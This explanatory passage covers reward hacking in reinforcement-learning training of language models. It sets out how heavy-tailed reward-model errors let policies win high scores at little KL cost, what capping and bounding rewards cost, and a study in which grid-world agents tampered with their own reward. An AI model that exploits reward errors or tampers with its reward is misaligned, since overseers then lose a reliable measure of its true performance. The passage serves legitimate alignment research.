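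Suppose the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. A new policy behaves the same, except that one response in 100,000 scores a million. This raises the average score by 10, but the KL divergence used in the penalty is only about 0.0003, because the policy is still almost identical to the original. If the original scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce a divergence of about five million, which no practical penalty would allow.

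Kwa and colleagues proved that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no better than it. Capping the reward prevents this. If no score can exceed 20, a policy has to reach the cap in about half its responses to raise the average by 10. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence for that increase would be about 3.8 with the cap, instead of 0.0003 without it.

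The limit has to apply to each response's score. Applying a sigmoid to the policy's average score doesn't work, because a few enormous scores can still raise that average.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty can provably raise true quality without limit. Two open reward models appeared light-tailed in tests. An automated search for high-scoring text found only very improbable sequences. If 1% of responses used one, the KL divergence would be 13.35 and the average score would rise by only about 0.02.

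This leaves the reward hacking in ordinary training unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that a reward model wrongly scores highly often make a response worse. In the three-answer example, the spurious feature occurs only in the worst answer. A cap can help in that example even though no score is extreme, but the theorem does not show where to set it.

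*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. It uses artificially created heavy tails to study an alternative to capping. This alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved.

### Costs of ignoring extremes

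Capping a reward also removes the incentive to improve beyond the cap. The loss is small if the reward model can't reliably tell good responses from excellent ones, but significant if it can. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that reward hacking occurs mainly because reward models fail to make this distinction. They propose improving the top of the scale with rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that they develop by comparing very good responses. A cap low enough to stop the original errors from affecting training would also prevent training from benefiting from these improvements.

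Ignoring fine differences does not generally make a reward safe either. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward "unhackable" if increasing its expected value can never reduce the true objective. They proved that if the policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, a reward can be unhackable only when it or the true objective is constant.

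A lower limit on the reward also has a drawback, because it can give severe and mild failures the same score. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) uses a reward for short answers that falls to zero at a maximum length. With limits of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, an answer of 2,500 tokens would earn 0.75, while answers of 4,000 and 40,000 tokens would both earn zero. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 when a model repeats its reasoning without reaching the right answer, but the final reward can't fall below zero. The penalty therefore lowers a response with partial credit of 0.5 to 0.2 but has no effect on a response with no credit.

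PAR can reward risk-taking when a response is likely to be poor. A response that always scores 2 points below the reference earns 0.12. A riskier one that scores 1 point above the reference a fifth of the time and 10 points below it otherwise earns 0.15 on average, although its average score is much lower. The log-sigmoid reverses this preference, giving the safer response −2.1 and the riskier one an average of −8.1.

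Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits and losses are heavy-tailed. Capping its rewards would remove its incentive to consider huge gains and losses, as reward clipping did for the Atari agent that risked losing 1,000 points.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested bounded rewards in small grid worlds where agents could tamper with part of their own reward. The agents had needs that grew over time, and tampering set the measured need to zero. The total reward for satisfying needs was limited, so an agent that abandoned its task could earn at most 0.75. On all 200 layouts, the best way of solving the task earned more than any policy that only collected this reward. But in one environment, the highest-scoring way of solving the task still involved tampering once or twice.
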